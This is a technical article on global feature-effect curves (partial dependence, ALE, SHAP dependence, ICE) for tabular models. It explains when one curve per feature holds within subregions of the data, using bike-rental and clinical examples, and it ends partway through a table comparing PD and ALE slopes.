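# Global feature effects in tabular models and whether they hold within subregions of the data

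## One curve per feature: how tabular models are explained

Tabular data has one row per case (a patient, a loan application, one hour of bicycle rentals) and one column per feature, a recorded property of the case such as age or temperature. A predictive model for such data is a function that takes the features of one row and returns a number that predicts a target, such as the patient's risk or the count of rentals. A global curve shows how that prediction changes, on average over the whole table, as one feature changes. Drawing one such curve for every feature is an established way to explain a model to people who did not build it.

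*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example with 270 patients and 13 features, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test, to predict the presence of heart disease. A single decision tree for that table is short enough to read in full. Single trees often predict rather poorly, though, so people combine hundreds of them or train a neural network. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that gradient boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, beat both linear models and neural networks on all three medical tables tested, the largest with 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. A model of that size is called a black box because people can run it but can't read through it to see how it makes its predictions.

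People want to know how a feature such as age affects a model's predictions. Apley and Zhu (2016) point out in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that if the predicted risk of a cardiac event falls as patients get older, either the model is unreliable or somebody has made a surprising discovery. A lender may also have to show a regulator that its credit model does not penalise applicants for their age or race. These motives have not changed much since. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) lists scientific discovery, trustworthiness, model refinement and transparency.

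### Models that are sums of curves

In a linear regression the answer is a single number. The prediction is a constant plus a coefficient times each feature, so the effect of age is a straight line and its coefficient is the slope. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each straight line with a smooth function whose form comes from the data. The result is the generalized additive model, or GAM:

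$$g\big(E[Y \mid x]\big) = s_0 + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_p(x_p)$$

Here $Y$ is the target, $x_1,\dots,x_p$ are the features of one case, $s_0$ is a constant and each $s_j$ is a shape function. To predict the target for a case, one adds the constant to the heights of all the curves at that case's values, then applies the inverse of $g$. Nothing else enters the prediction, so the plots of the shape functions show the whole model. Hastie and Tibshirani estimated the functions one at a time, repeatedly, using a scatterplot smoother that fitted a least-squares line to the neighbourhood of each data point.

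The function $g$ is the link function, and it sets the scale on which the curves add up. With rental counts, $g$ can leave the prediction as it is. With a yes-or-no target it cannot, because the curves can sum to values such as 1.4 or −3, which are not valid probabilities. The usual choice is then the log-odds, $g(p) = \log[p/(1-p)]$, so the vertical axis of every shape function is in log-odds too. Suppose the curve for age rises by 1 between 50 and 70. For a patient whom the other features put at a probability of 50%, that step raises the probability to 73%. For a patient at 5%, it raises the probability to about 12.5%. Although both patients share one curve, the effect of age in percentage points is about three times as large for the first. Survival models use a different scale. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction framework for several types of outcome, plots its curves for a Cox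 model (the standard regression for times until an event) as contributions to the log of the relative hazard, where the hazard is the momentary risk of the event.

### What a sum of curves leaves out

A GAM has no room for an interaction, which is the dependence of one feature's effect on the value of another feature. Take an invented model of daily bicycle rentals with two features: the temperature $t$ in degrees, and an indicator $w$ that equals 1 on working days and 0 on days off. If the model is

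$$f(t, w) = 100 + 4t + 20w,$$

then one extra degree adds 4 rentals on any day of the week, and a line with slope 4 is a full description of what temperature does. Now add one term:

$$f(t, w) = 100 + 4t + 20w - 3tw$$

An extra degree still adds 4 rentals on a day off but only 1 on a working day, perhaps because commuters have to reach the office whatever the weather. A single line for temperature therefore can't be right for both kinds of day.

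The general definition follows the same idea. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, take it from earlier work by Friedman and Popescu: features $j$ and $k$ interact if the average of $(\partial^2 f/\partial x_j\,\partial x_k)^2$ over the data is greater than zero, so that somewhere the slope in one feature changes as the other feature moves. (For a yes-or-no feature like $w$, a difference takes the place of the derivative; in the example it is −3.) If feature $j$ interacts with nothing, the model splits cleanly into two parts,

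$$f(x) = h_j(x_j) + h_{-j}(x_{-j}),$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all features other than $j$.

People often confuse interactions, which are a property of the model, with correlations, which are a property of the data. Month and temperature are correlated in any weather record from Washington, but they interact only if the model treats a warm day in March differently from an equally warm day in July. People also often overlook that interactions depend on the scale of the model's output, so any question about whether a model contains them has to specify the scale. In the example of the two patients, age interacts with every other feature on the probability scale but with none on the log-odds scale. Likewise, a product of two positive features is an interaction, but its logarithm is a plain sum.

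### Curves drawn from a black box

In a GAM, a feature's global curve is part of the model, so changing it would change the predictions. For a black box, analysts compute the curve afterwards by running the model many times and summarizing the results. The plots look the same, with the feature on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical one. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a Python package of the same name, points out that reading one global curve per feature amounts to reading a GAM that stands in for the black box. Four methods of computing such curves are in common use.

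Partial dependence (PD) is the oldest. It comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting. For a table of $n$ cases, the PD curve of feature $j$ at the value $v$ is

$$\hat f_j^{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big).$$

To compute the PD curve at a value $v$, we set the feature to $v$ in every row, leave the other columns unchanged, run the model on all the rows and average the predictions. We then repeat this for other values of $v$. Without the averaging step, each row gives its own curve, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It plots the local effect, meaning how the output for that one case changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The PD curve is the pointwise average of the ICE curves. In the second rentals model, if five days in seven are working days, the PD curve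 for temperature has a slope of $4 - 3 \cdot \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 1.86$, although there is no day on which an extra degree adds 1.86 rentals.

From the start, Friedman described the average as a useful summary if the shape of the model's dependence on one feature does not vary too strongly with the other features. He considered it a complete summary if the model is a sum or product of a part that includes the feature and a part that does not. He also suggested drawing the curve for a few randomly chosen cases and comparing them with the average, which is essentially an ICE plot.

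PD has a practical weakness. If one overwrites the temperature with 35 degrees in every row, some of those rows are January nights, and the model has to predict for a kind of night it has never seen. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu proposed as the remedy, only ever move a case a short way. The recipe divides the range of the feature into intervals with boundaries $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, usually so that each interval holds about the same number of cases. For every case in an interval, it runs the model twice, once with the feature at the upper boundary and once at the lower, and takes the difference. It averages these differences within the interval, and then adds up the averages from left to right:

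$$\hat g_j^{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_j^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \Big[ f\big(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. The height of the curve at $v$ is the sum of the small average steps up to $v$, each measured on cases that were already nearby.

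SHAP dependence starts from individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and used it to divide a prediction among features. Write $f_W(x)$ for the prediction to expect when only the features in the set $W$ are known, and $B_\pi$ for the set of features that come before feature $j$ when all $p$ features stand in the order $\pi$. The share of feature $j$ in the prediction for the case $x$ is

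$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f_{B_\pi\cup\{j\}}(x) - f_{B_\pi}(x)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all $p!$ possible orders.

The share of feature $j$ is the average change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the case's features. The shares of all the features, plus the average prediction, add up to the prediction for the case. In a linear model with independent features, the share is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, $\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - E[x_j])$, which is again a straight line in $x_j$.

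A SHAP dependence plot shows one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical. Two cases of the same age can have different Shapley values for age, so the dots form a cloud. Gkolemis and colleagues' package turns the cloud into a curve by averaging the dots within narrow bins. Shapley values were long hard to compute because the number of possible feature orderings grows very quickly as the table gains features. Lundberg and colleagues found an exact algorithm for tree models that is fast enough to run on every row of a large table. They estimated that earlier sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time on their kidney-disease data alone.

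The distilled additive explanation works differently from the other three, in that it fits a new model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, discard the true outcomes in the table, put the black box's own outputs in their place, and train a GAM to reproduce them. For a black box $F$ and $T$ training cases, they choose the constant $h_0$ and the curves $h_1,\dots,h_p$ that minimise

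$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^{t}) - h_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{p} h_j(x_j^{t})\Big)^2.$$

These are the curves whose sum is closest, in squared error, to the black box's output. For classification, $F$ is the log-odds, for the reason given above. If the black box contains interactions, the student GAM's curves capture as much of them as a sum of curves can, and the rest is a residual that the plots don't show.

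When a black-box model is additive, the choice of method hardly matters. Apley and Zhu show that PD and ALE both return each feature's true function, up to a constant. With interactions or correlated features, the methods can disagree because each takes a different average.

Standard software now implements all of these methods. Gkolemis and colleagues compared their own package with nine other libraries as they stood in July 2026. Seven of those nine draw global PD curves, including scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python. Three draw ALE curves, and three draw SHAP dependence plots. In applied work, *BRP-GABLE* uses ALE with 20 intervals per feature to show how a fitted survival model responds to each continuous feature.

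### Why the height of a curve means little

Suppose someone adds 5 to every point of one shape function in a GAM and subtracts 5 from every point of another. Each prediction stays exactly as it was. The data therefore cannot settle how high a curve sits, and authors settle it by convention instead. They centre the curve, which means that they subtract its own average:

$$\hat f_j^{\,c}(v) = \hat f_j(v) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_j\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)$$

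Hastie and Tibshirani required every shape function to average zero, and ALE curves follow the same rule. Centering matters a great deal for ALE because the height of a raw curve is arbitrary, set by starting the sum near zero at the left edge of the data. A raw PD curve lies around the average prediction.

After centring, a height of −20 at some temperature means that the feature contributes 20 fewer rentals there than it does on average. Even centred curves can sit at slightly different heights, since some authors average over the cases in the table and others over an evenly spaced grid of feature values. Apley and Zhu add the mean prediction back in some of their plots, so that the axis shows actual rentals. None of these choices changes a curve's shape, which is how much it rises between two values, how steep it is and where it turns. People comparing two curves for the same feature should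 therefore compare their shapes.

### The hour of the day in Washington

The standard example in this literature is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013), which records hourly and daily rentals from Capital Bikeshare, the public bicycle scheme of Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The hourly version has about 17,400 rows, one per hour (published counts differ by a dozen or so). Its columns give the hour, month, year, weekday, temperature, humidity, wind speed and a four-step grade of the weather from clear to heavy rain. Another column, `workingday`, is 1 if the day is neither a weekend day nor a holiday. The target is the number of bicycles rented in that hour, which ranges from 1 to 977.

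Models predict these counts well. The neural network that Gkolemis and colleagues trained on the table has a typical error of about 54 rentals on hours it had not seen, compared with a standard deviation of 181 in the counts. The hour is by far its most influential feature, and the global curve for the hour fits the pattern of people commuting to and from work. Apley and Zhu, using a smaller network and ALE, describe a rise to a first peak at about eight in the morning, a drop to moderate levels through the late morning and early afternoon, and a second peak between five and six in the evening.

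Most of the city doesn't commute on Saturdays, Sundays and holidays. Herbinger and colleagues used a single fitted model to draw the hour-of-day curve separately for working days and days off. The working-day curve has two commuting peaks, while the day-off curve has a single peak of leisure rides in the middle of the day, when the global curve is in its trough. About two days in three are working days, so their pattern dominates the average and the leisure peak almost disappears. The effect of the hour also depends on the weather. Apley and Zhu found that bad weather reduces rentals more during rush hours than at quiet times.

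The global curve is a correct average, and the model behind it accurately captures the difference between a Tuesday and a Sunday. But someone who uses only the curve to decide how many bicycles to put out at eight o'clock on a Sunday morning will prepare for a rush that the model does not predict. Nothing in the plot shows that Sundays differ. For which rows of the table does a global curve describe what the model does, and how could someone who has only the curve find out?

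## When one curve holds in every part of the data

The global curve alone doesn't show whether it holds in every part of the data. Suppose one model raises its output by 1 for every extra unit of a feature in every row. A second model raises it by 2 in 80% of rows and lowers it by 3 in the rest. Since $0.8 \cdot 2 - 0.2 \cdot 3 = 1$, both models have the same global curve, a straight line with slope 1. That line is right for every row under the first model and for none under the second. To tell the models apart, one has to look at the individual rows behind the average.

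### From single cases to subregions

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the ICE plot, which draws one line per case to show whether a feature's effect differs between cases. The line for case $i$ shows the local effect of feature $j$, which is the function $v \mapsto f(v, x_{-j}^{(i)})$.

ICE curves usually sit at very different heights because the other features raise or lower each prediction, which makes a raw ICE plot hard to read. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the median home price in Boston's census tracts and plotted the effect of the average age of a tract's homes. The PD curve was almost flat, with perhaps a slight fall. When they shifted the ICE curves so that they all started at zero, the curves spread apart. The predicted price rose with age for some tracts and fell for others, and the differences reached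 about 14% of the range of prices. The predicted price tended to rise in tracts with larger homes.

Pinning every curve to zero at the left edge has a drawback, which is that all cases seem to agree there and to disagree more and more towards the right. Subtracting each curve's own mean avoids this. The centred local effect of case $i$ is

$$c_i(v) = f\big(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x_j^{(k)}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big).$$

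Now take a subregion $R$, which is a part of the data that simple conditions pick out, such as "working days" or "patients over 60 with high blood pressure". If it contains $n_R$ cases, its regional curve is the average of their local effects. After centring, the regional and global curves are

$$m_R(v) = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i \in R} c_i(v), \qquad m(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(v),$$

and the mismatch of the subregion is the difference between them:

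$$\Delta_R(v) = m_R(v) - m(v).$$

A global curve holds in a subregion if the mismatch is zero, or too small to matter, at every value $v$. Both curves have to be centred on the same set of feature values, or the mismatch will contain a meaningless constant.

If subregions divide up the whole table, the global curve is the average of their regional curves, weighted by size. The weighted mismatches therefore add up to zero at every $v$. With two subregions of unequal size, any mismatch is larger in the smaller one.

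The error for a single case splits into two parts:

$$c_i(v) - m(v) = \underbrace{\big[c_i(v) - m_R(v)\big]}_{\text{case against its subregion}} + \underbrace{\Delta_R(v)}_{\text{subregion against the whole}}$$

Aggregation bias is the total error from using the average curve for cases whose local effects differ from it. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) lists it, along with extrapolation, as a known problem of these curves. The average itself is correct. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proves that, when the feature is independent of the others, no other single curve comes closer to the local effects in mean squared error, and that the remaining error is exactly the heterogeneity of those effects. The remedies are to use more than one curve or to warn readers about the limits of the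 single curve.

### A minority with the opposite slope

The second model from the start of this section is worth working through. Suppose that the feature has the same distribution in both groups, so that knowing its value says nothing about which group a case belongs to. (Without this assumption, PD, ALE and SHAP dependence can each give a different curve.)

| Group | Share of cases | Local slope | Slope of the global curve | Mismatch in slope |
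|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Minority | 20% | −3 | +1 | −4 |

When the feature rises by 5 units, the global curve shows the model's prediction rising by 5. The prediction actually rises by 10 for a majority case, twice what the curve shows. For a minority case it falls by 15, so the curve has the wrong direction and is off by 20.

In general, if the two slopes differ by $d$ and the minority's share is $q$, the global slope is off by $qd$ for the majority and by $(1-q)d$ for the minority. If the minority shrinks to 1% of the table, the global slope becomes 1.95, which is nearly perfect for the other 99% and would do very well in any overall measure of accuracy. For the minority, however, the error grows from 4 to 4.95. A global curve is therefore least reliable for small groups, whose errors are also the least visible in an average over all cases. If the minority's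 share were 40%, the global slope would be $0.6 \cdot 2 - 0.4 \cdot 3 = 0$, and the feature would seem to have no effect.

### Effects that cancel

Herbinger and colleagues use a simulated function with exactly this kind of cancellation, adapted from one of Goldstein's:

$$Y = \begin{cases} \phantom{-}3X_1 + X_3 & \text{if } X_3 > 0 \\ -3X_1 + X_3 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

plus a little noise. The features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $X_2$ has no effect. They trained a small neural network on 500 draws, and it explained 94% of the variance of the target in new data. Its global PD curve for $X_1$ is nearly horizontal. Anyone who saw only that plot would conclude that the model ignores $X_1$, although for every single case $X_1$ moves the output by 6 from one end of its range to the other.

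The curve for $X_3$ is also misleading, though less obviously. Averaged over $X_1$, the function is $X_3$, a line with slope 1. But as $X_3$ passes zero, the true function jumps up by 6 when $X_1 = 1$ and drops by 6 when $X_1 = -1$. An interaction always involves at least two features, so when it makes one feature's global curve misleading, the curves of the other features involved tend to be misleading too.

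Flat averages like this occur in real data. Goldstein and colleagues studied a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They fitted a sum-of-trees model to the patients' depression scores after 15 weeks, with the treatment and 37 other features as inputs. On average, switching the treatment did not change the predicted score. For individual patients, the change ranged from −3 to +3 points, nearly 20% of the range of scores in the trial, which Goldstein and colleagues call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

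Curved effects can cancel too. Suppose half the cases follow $x^2$ and the other half $-x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both halves. The global curve is zero everywhere, even though predictions are highest at the extremes of $x$ in the first half and lowest there in the second. The mismatch is $v^2 - \tfrac13$ in the first half and $\tfrac13 - v^2$ in the second (the $\tfrac13$ comes from centring).

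Checking for such differences requires comparing the curves point by point, because a single average slope per group can miss them. Here, the curve $x^2$ falls from 1 to 0 and climbs back to 1, so its average slope over the range is zero. The average slopes for $-x^2$ and for the whole table are also zero. Yet the two groups' slopes at a value $v$, which are $2v$ and $-2v$, differ unless $v = 0$.

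Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, constructed a harder version with three features:

$$Y = X_1^2 \, X_2 \, (1 + X_3) + \text{noise},$$

where the features are independent and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both normally distributed around −1. Every case has a parabola as its local effect of $X_1$. The factor $X_2(1+X_3)$ determines how steep the parabola is and whether it opens upwards or downwards. Because $1 + X_3$ is zero on average, so is the PD curve for $X_1$. The authors trained several kinds of models on 100,000 fresh draws each, and all of them had PD curves close to zero. More data or a better model would not have helped, since the curve is flat for the true function too.

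### The condition for an exact curve

A global curve is safe for every case if its feature interacts with nothing, so that the model splits in two as in the previous section:

$$f(x) = h_j(x_j) + h_{-j}(x_{-j}).$$

1. Case $i$ then has the local effect $h_j(v) + h_{-j}(x_{-j}^{(i)})$. The second term does not contain $v$, so it is just a number that sets the height of the ICE curve.
2. The mean of that ICE curve is $\bar h_j + h_{-j}(x_{-j}^{(i)})$, where $\bar h_j$ is the average of $h_j$ over the values in the table.
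3. Subtracting the mean removes the number and leaves $c_i(v) = h_j(v) - \bar h_j$.

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so all centred local effects are the same curve. Any average of them is also that curve, and the mismatch is zero in every subregion. The lines in the raw ICE plot are parallel.

This condition allows the other features to interact with each other in any way, because those interactions are all contained in $h_{-j}$. A black-box model can therefore have an exact global curve for humidity and a very inaccurate one for the hour of the day.

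The converse also holds. Suppose the centred local effects coincide for every possible combination of the other features. Let $u(v)$ be the common curve and $a(x_{-j})$ the mean that centring removed. Then $f(x) = u(x_j) + a(x_{-j})$, which is the sum we started from. One curve is therefore exact for all cases if and only if there are no interactions with feature $j$.

Nobody can check every combination in practice, so an analyst usually picks one division of the data, such as men and women, and compares the two regional curves. The model contains an interaction if the curves differ, but it may also contain one if they agree, because opposite effects can cancel within each part. Liu and Hiabu's function shows this when the data are split into cases with positive and negative $X_2$. Within each half, $1 + X_3$ still averages zero, so both regional curves for $X_1$ are flat, like the global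 curve, even though both halves contain many steep parabolas. A split on $X_3$ at −1 would have revealed them, because the regional curve is then about $-0.64\,X_1^2$ above the split and $+0.64\,X_1^2$ below it. If $X_2$ had a mean of zero instead of −1, a split on $X_3$ alone would not reveal them either, and only a combination of conditions on both features would separate the parabolas that open upwards from the others.

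So a finding such as "the effect of income is the same for men and women" applies only to that split. The curve may still be wrong for individual men and women, and young women may still differ from older women. Only the ICE curves can show that the curve is right for each person, because if they are identical, averaging them hides no differences.

### Main effects and interactions

How much of a model fits into one-feature curves, and where does the rest go? The functional ANOVA decomposition gives an exact answer. (The name comes from the analysis of variance, but the method is different from the classical test that compares group means.) It writes any model as a sum of a constant, one function per feature, one function per pair of features, and so on up to a function of all the features at once:

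$$f(x) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + g_{1 2 \dots p}(x).$$

The $g_j$ are the main effects, and all later terms are interactions. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) points out that a model with no interactions is a GAM.

Written like this, the decomposition is not yet unique. *SCAN* (2026) has a neat example:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2).$$

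Both sides are the same function, but the main effect of $x_1$ increases on the left and decreases on the right. Without a further rule, even the sign of a main effect is arbitrary. The usual rule is the sum-to-zero condition: averaging a component over any one of its own features, with the others held fixed, must give zero. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) states the theorem, which goes back to Hooker and Owen, that exactly one decomposition satisfies this condition. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have mean zero, the left-hand decomposition satisfies it and the right-hand one does not, because averaging $x_1(x_2+2)$ over $x_2$ gives $2x_1$, a main effect that should not be in the interaction term.

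*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute the components from the bottom up. The constant $g_0$ is the average prediction. The main effect of a feature is its PD curve minus $g_0$. The component for a pair is the average prediction with both features fixed, minus their two main effects and $g_0$. Components for larger sets are computed the same way, by subtracting the components of all smaller subsets.

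Apply this to the rentals model from the previous section, $f(t,w) = 100 + 4t + 20w - 3tw$, where $t$ is the temperature and $w$ is 1 on working days. Suppose that the average temperature is 15 degrees and that working days, five in seven, are as warm as days off. The result is

$$f(t,w) = 142.1 + 1.86\,(t - 15) - 25\,\big(w - \tfrac57\big) - 3\,(t-15)\big(w - \tfrac57\big).$$

The $+20w$ term in the first formula gives the effect of a working day at zero degrees, while the main effect of −25 is the average effect, at 15 degrees.

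The last term contains the mismatch. On days off, $w$ is 0, so the term equals $2.14\,(t-15)$, and adding it to the main effect gives the actual slope of 4 for those days. On working days it equals $-0.86\,(t-15)$, which reduces the slope to 1. In general, when features are independent, the mismatch of a subregion is the average, over its cases, of all interaction terms that contain feature $j$. Herbinger and colleagues prove a closely related theorem: the spread of the centred local effects around their average depends only on those terms, however strong or nonlinear the main effect is.

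*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) shows that the global PD curve equals a constant plus the feature's main effect and includes no interactions. It also shows that, under a suitable rule, this remains true when the features are correlated.

A feature's global curve depends on the population over which it is averaged. Hiabu and colleagues give the example $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the slope in $x_1$ is $1 + 2x_2$ and so varies from case to case. The global curve for $x_1$ rises with slope 1 in a table where $x_2$ has a mean of zero, but falls with slope −1 in a table where that mean is −1. The slope at any given value of $x_2$ is the same in both tables. If a hospital receives a model and its curves from another hospital with different patients, the predictions may still be accurate even though the curves no longer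 apply.

Few people compute the whole decomposition, since $p$ features give $2^p$ components, or 8,192 for the heart-disease table with 13 features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, explain that when features are independent, the components are all orthogonal, so each accounts for its own share of the model's variance. Dependent features leave only a weaker, hierarchical form of orthogonality, and the shares overlap. For most purposes it is enough to know that the decomposition exists and that a global curve is one term of it.

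### Patterns that look like a mismatch

A nonlinear curve, even one that turns or jumps, can be exact for every case. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data from $Y = X_1^2 + X_2$ plus noise and fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two features. The ICE curves for $X_1$ were nearly all the same parabola at different heights. The slope of such a curve changes with the feature's value, but at any given value it is the same for every case.

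When groups occupy different parts of a feature's range, it is easy to mistake a difference in their average slopes for a difference in their curves. Suppose the model is $x^2$ for everyone, and one group has values between 0 and 1 while the other has values between 1 and 2. Their average slopes are 1 and 3. Somebody who fits a straight line to each group will report that the feature matters three times as much in the second, even though the same curve describes both groups perfectly.

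If the model predicts 20 more rentals on working days at every temperature, the two regional curves differ only in level, so they are parallel and their mismatch is zero. The curves are centred first because people often mistake two separate lines in a plot for two different effects.

The levels of the curves still matter for the prediction itself. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* presents a model that predicts bicycle rentals by adding up regional curves. At eight in the morning, its curve for the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. The model centres the two curves jointly, because centring each one separately would erase part of the gap between them and make the predictions less accurate. Only the shapes of the curves are needed to see how the prediction changes when the hour moves from eight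 to ten.

In **Simpson's paradox**, a trend that exists within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. For example, suppose group A has feature values 0, 1 and 2 with outcomes 0, −1 and −2, and group B has feature values 3, 4 and 5 with outcomes 7, 6 and 5. Within each group, the outcome falls by 1 per unit of the feature. But a straight line fitted to all six points rises by about 1.57 per unit, because group B has both higher feature values and higher outcomes.

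Simpson's paradox resembles the 80/20 example because in both, a summary of the whole table has the wrong sign for at least some cases. In the 80/20 example, this happens because of an interaction, and the group has no link to the feature's value. Simpson's paradox requires a link between the group and the feature, but it can occur without an interaction. A model that includes the group as a feature can fit the six points exactly with $f = -x + 10 \cdot [\text{group B}]$. This model is additive, so its PD curve has slope −1 and holds for all six cases.

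The slope of a PD curve at any value is the average of the local slopes there, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. In the 80/20 example, +1 lies between −3 and +2. An average of local effects can be wrong for a minority, and sometimes for everyone, but it cannot reverse a direction that all cases share. The pooled slope does reverse it, since it is 1.57 although both group slopes are −1.

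If the group column is missing from the table, however, a linear model will learn the pooled slope, and all of its ICE curves will rise by 1.57 per unit. Examining the curves cannot reveal this problem, because the model does apply the same slope to every case.

A local effect describes how the model's output changes when someone edits one cell of the table. It doesn't describe the causal effect on the patient of changing what that cell records. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish two attitudes a researcher can take when ICE curves diverge. If the fitted model will be used to make decisions, the divergence matters in its own right because it determines future predictions. If the researcher wants to learn about the process that produced the data, the divergence is only a hint that needs a separate test.

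Even a correct model of the data can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about what causes what. Hiabu and colleagues consider a case where features like gender and ethnicity influence both the other features and the outcome. Under their assumed causal graph, averaging over gender and ethnicity gives the expected outcome of intervening on the other features. The same average would not have this meaning under a different graph, such as one with a hidden common cause.

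Epidemiologists make another distinction that applies to subregions. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* separates effect modification, where the effect of one exposure differs between levels of another variable, from causal interaction, which concerns the joint effect of two exposures such as smoking and asbestos. In the depression trial, the model's predictions for the drug depend on marital status. If the drug's effect really differs by marital status, that could help a doctor choose a treatment, but it would not follow that a patient who gets married should change treatments, since marital status may just be a proxy for something else, such as age or income.

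### The scale of the output

A global curve can be exact on one output scale and inexact on another, because interactions depend on the scale. In an additive model of the log-odds, each feature's curve $s_j$ is exact on the log-odds scale, because moving the feature from $a$ to $b$ changes the log-odds by $s_j(b) - s_j(a)$ for everyone. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) calls this the ceteris paribus principle.

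The global curve that was exact in log-odds is no longer exact when the same predictions are converted to probabilities. The two patients from the previous section, with risks of 50% and 5%, gain 23 and 7.5 percentage points from the same step of +1 in log-odds. If half the patients are of each kind, the global curve on the probability scale rises by about 15 points, which is about 8 points too low for the first kind and about 8 points too high for the second.

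The size of the change first grows and then shrinks as the starting risk rises. In an example from *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022), a feature multiplies a person's odds by five, which raises a risk of 10% to about 36%, an increase of 26 percentage points. The same factor would add 33 points to a risk of 50% but only 8 points to a risk of 90%, which can rise by at most 10.

Survival models have the same property. Langbein and colleagues prove that a Cox model with no interactions in the log-hazard does have interactions in the hazard and in the probability of survival. For example, doubling the hazard squares the probability of survival, so a 90% chance drops to 81%, a loss of 9 points, and a 50% chance drops to 25%, a loss of 25 points. The effect on survival also varies over time for the same patient, who may have a 90% chance of surviving one year and a 50% chance of surviving five.

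The right scale depends on the question. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. A doctor telling patients how many percentage points a treatment will take off their risk needs differences in probability, while an analyst checking whether a logistic GAM has left something out needs log-odds. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when two variables both affect an outcome, the effect of one always varies with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, so it is usually possible to find a mismatch between groups by choosing the scale.

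If changing a feature from one value to another raises the output for one case and lowers it for another, it will do so on every scale that preserves order. Log-odds and probability, for example, always rise and fall together, as do a positive number and its logarithm. Transformations that don't preserve order can create reversals where there were none. The plain sum $x_1 + x_2$ always rises in $x_1$, while $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$, an example from *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), rises or falls in $x_1$ depending on $x_2$. Changing to another order-preserving scale could therefore make the effects agree for the two patients with risks of 50% and 5%, but not for the majority and the minority in the 80/20 example.

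## Which average a global curve takes

The 80/20 example in the previous section assumed that the feature had the same distribution in the majority and the minority. Few real tables meet this condition. When it doesn't hold, different methods give different global curves for the same model, and one curve can even rise where another falls, because each method takes a different average of the same local effects.

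### Overall shares and shares near a value

Suppose that subregions divide up the table, and that all cases in subregion $R$ have the same local slope $s_R(v)$ at the feature value $v$. The slopes of the PD and ALE curves at $v$ are then

$$\text{PD: } \sum_R \pi_R\, s_R(v), \qquad\qquad \text{ALE: } \sum_R \pi_R(v)\, s_R(v),$$

where $\pi_R$ is the share of $R$ in the whole table and $\pi_R(v)$ is its share among the cases whose feature value is close to $v$. PD uses the overall share because it sets the feature to $v$ in every row, whatever value the row had before. ALE uses only the rows that were already near $v$.

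In the 80/20 example, the majority has slope +2 and the minority has slope −3. If $q(v)$ is the minority's share near $v$, the ALE slope is $2 - 5q(v)$. It is +1 where the minority makes up 20% of cases, zero where it makes up 40%, and −1 where it makes up 60%. The PD slope is +1 everywhere. To see what this does to the curves, let the feature run from 0 to 10, put a fifth of the cases in each stretch of 2 units, and let the minority gather at the high end:

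| Feature value | Minority share | PD slope | ALE slope | Height of ALE curve at end of stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0% | +1 | +2 | 4 |
| 2–4 | 0% | +1 | +2 | 8 |
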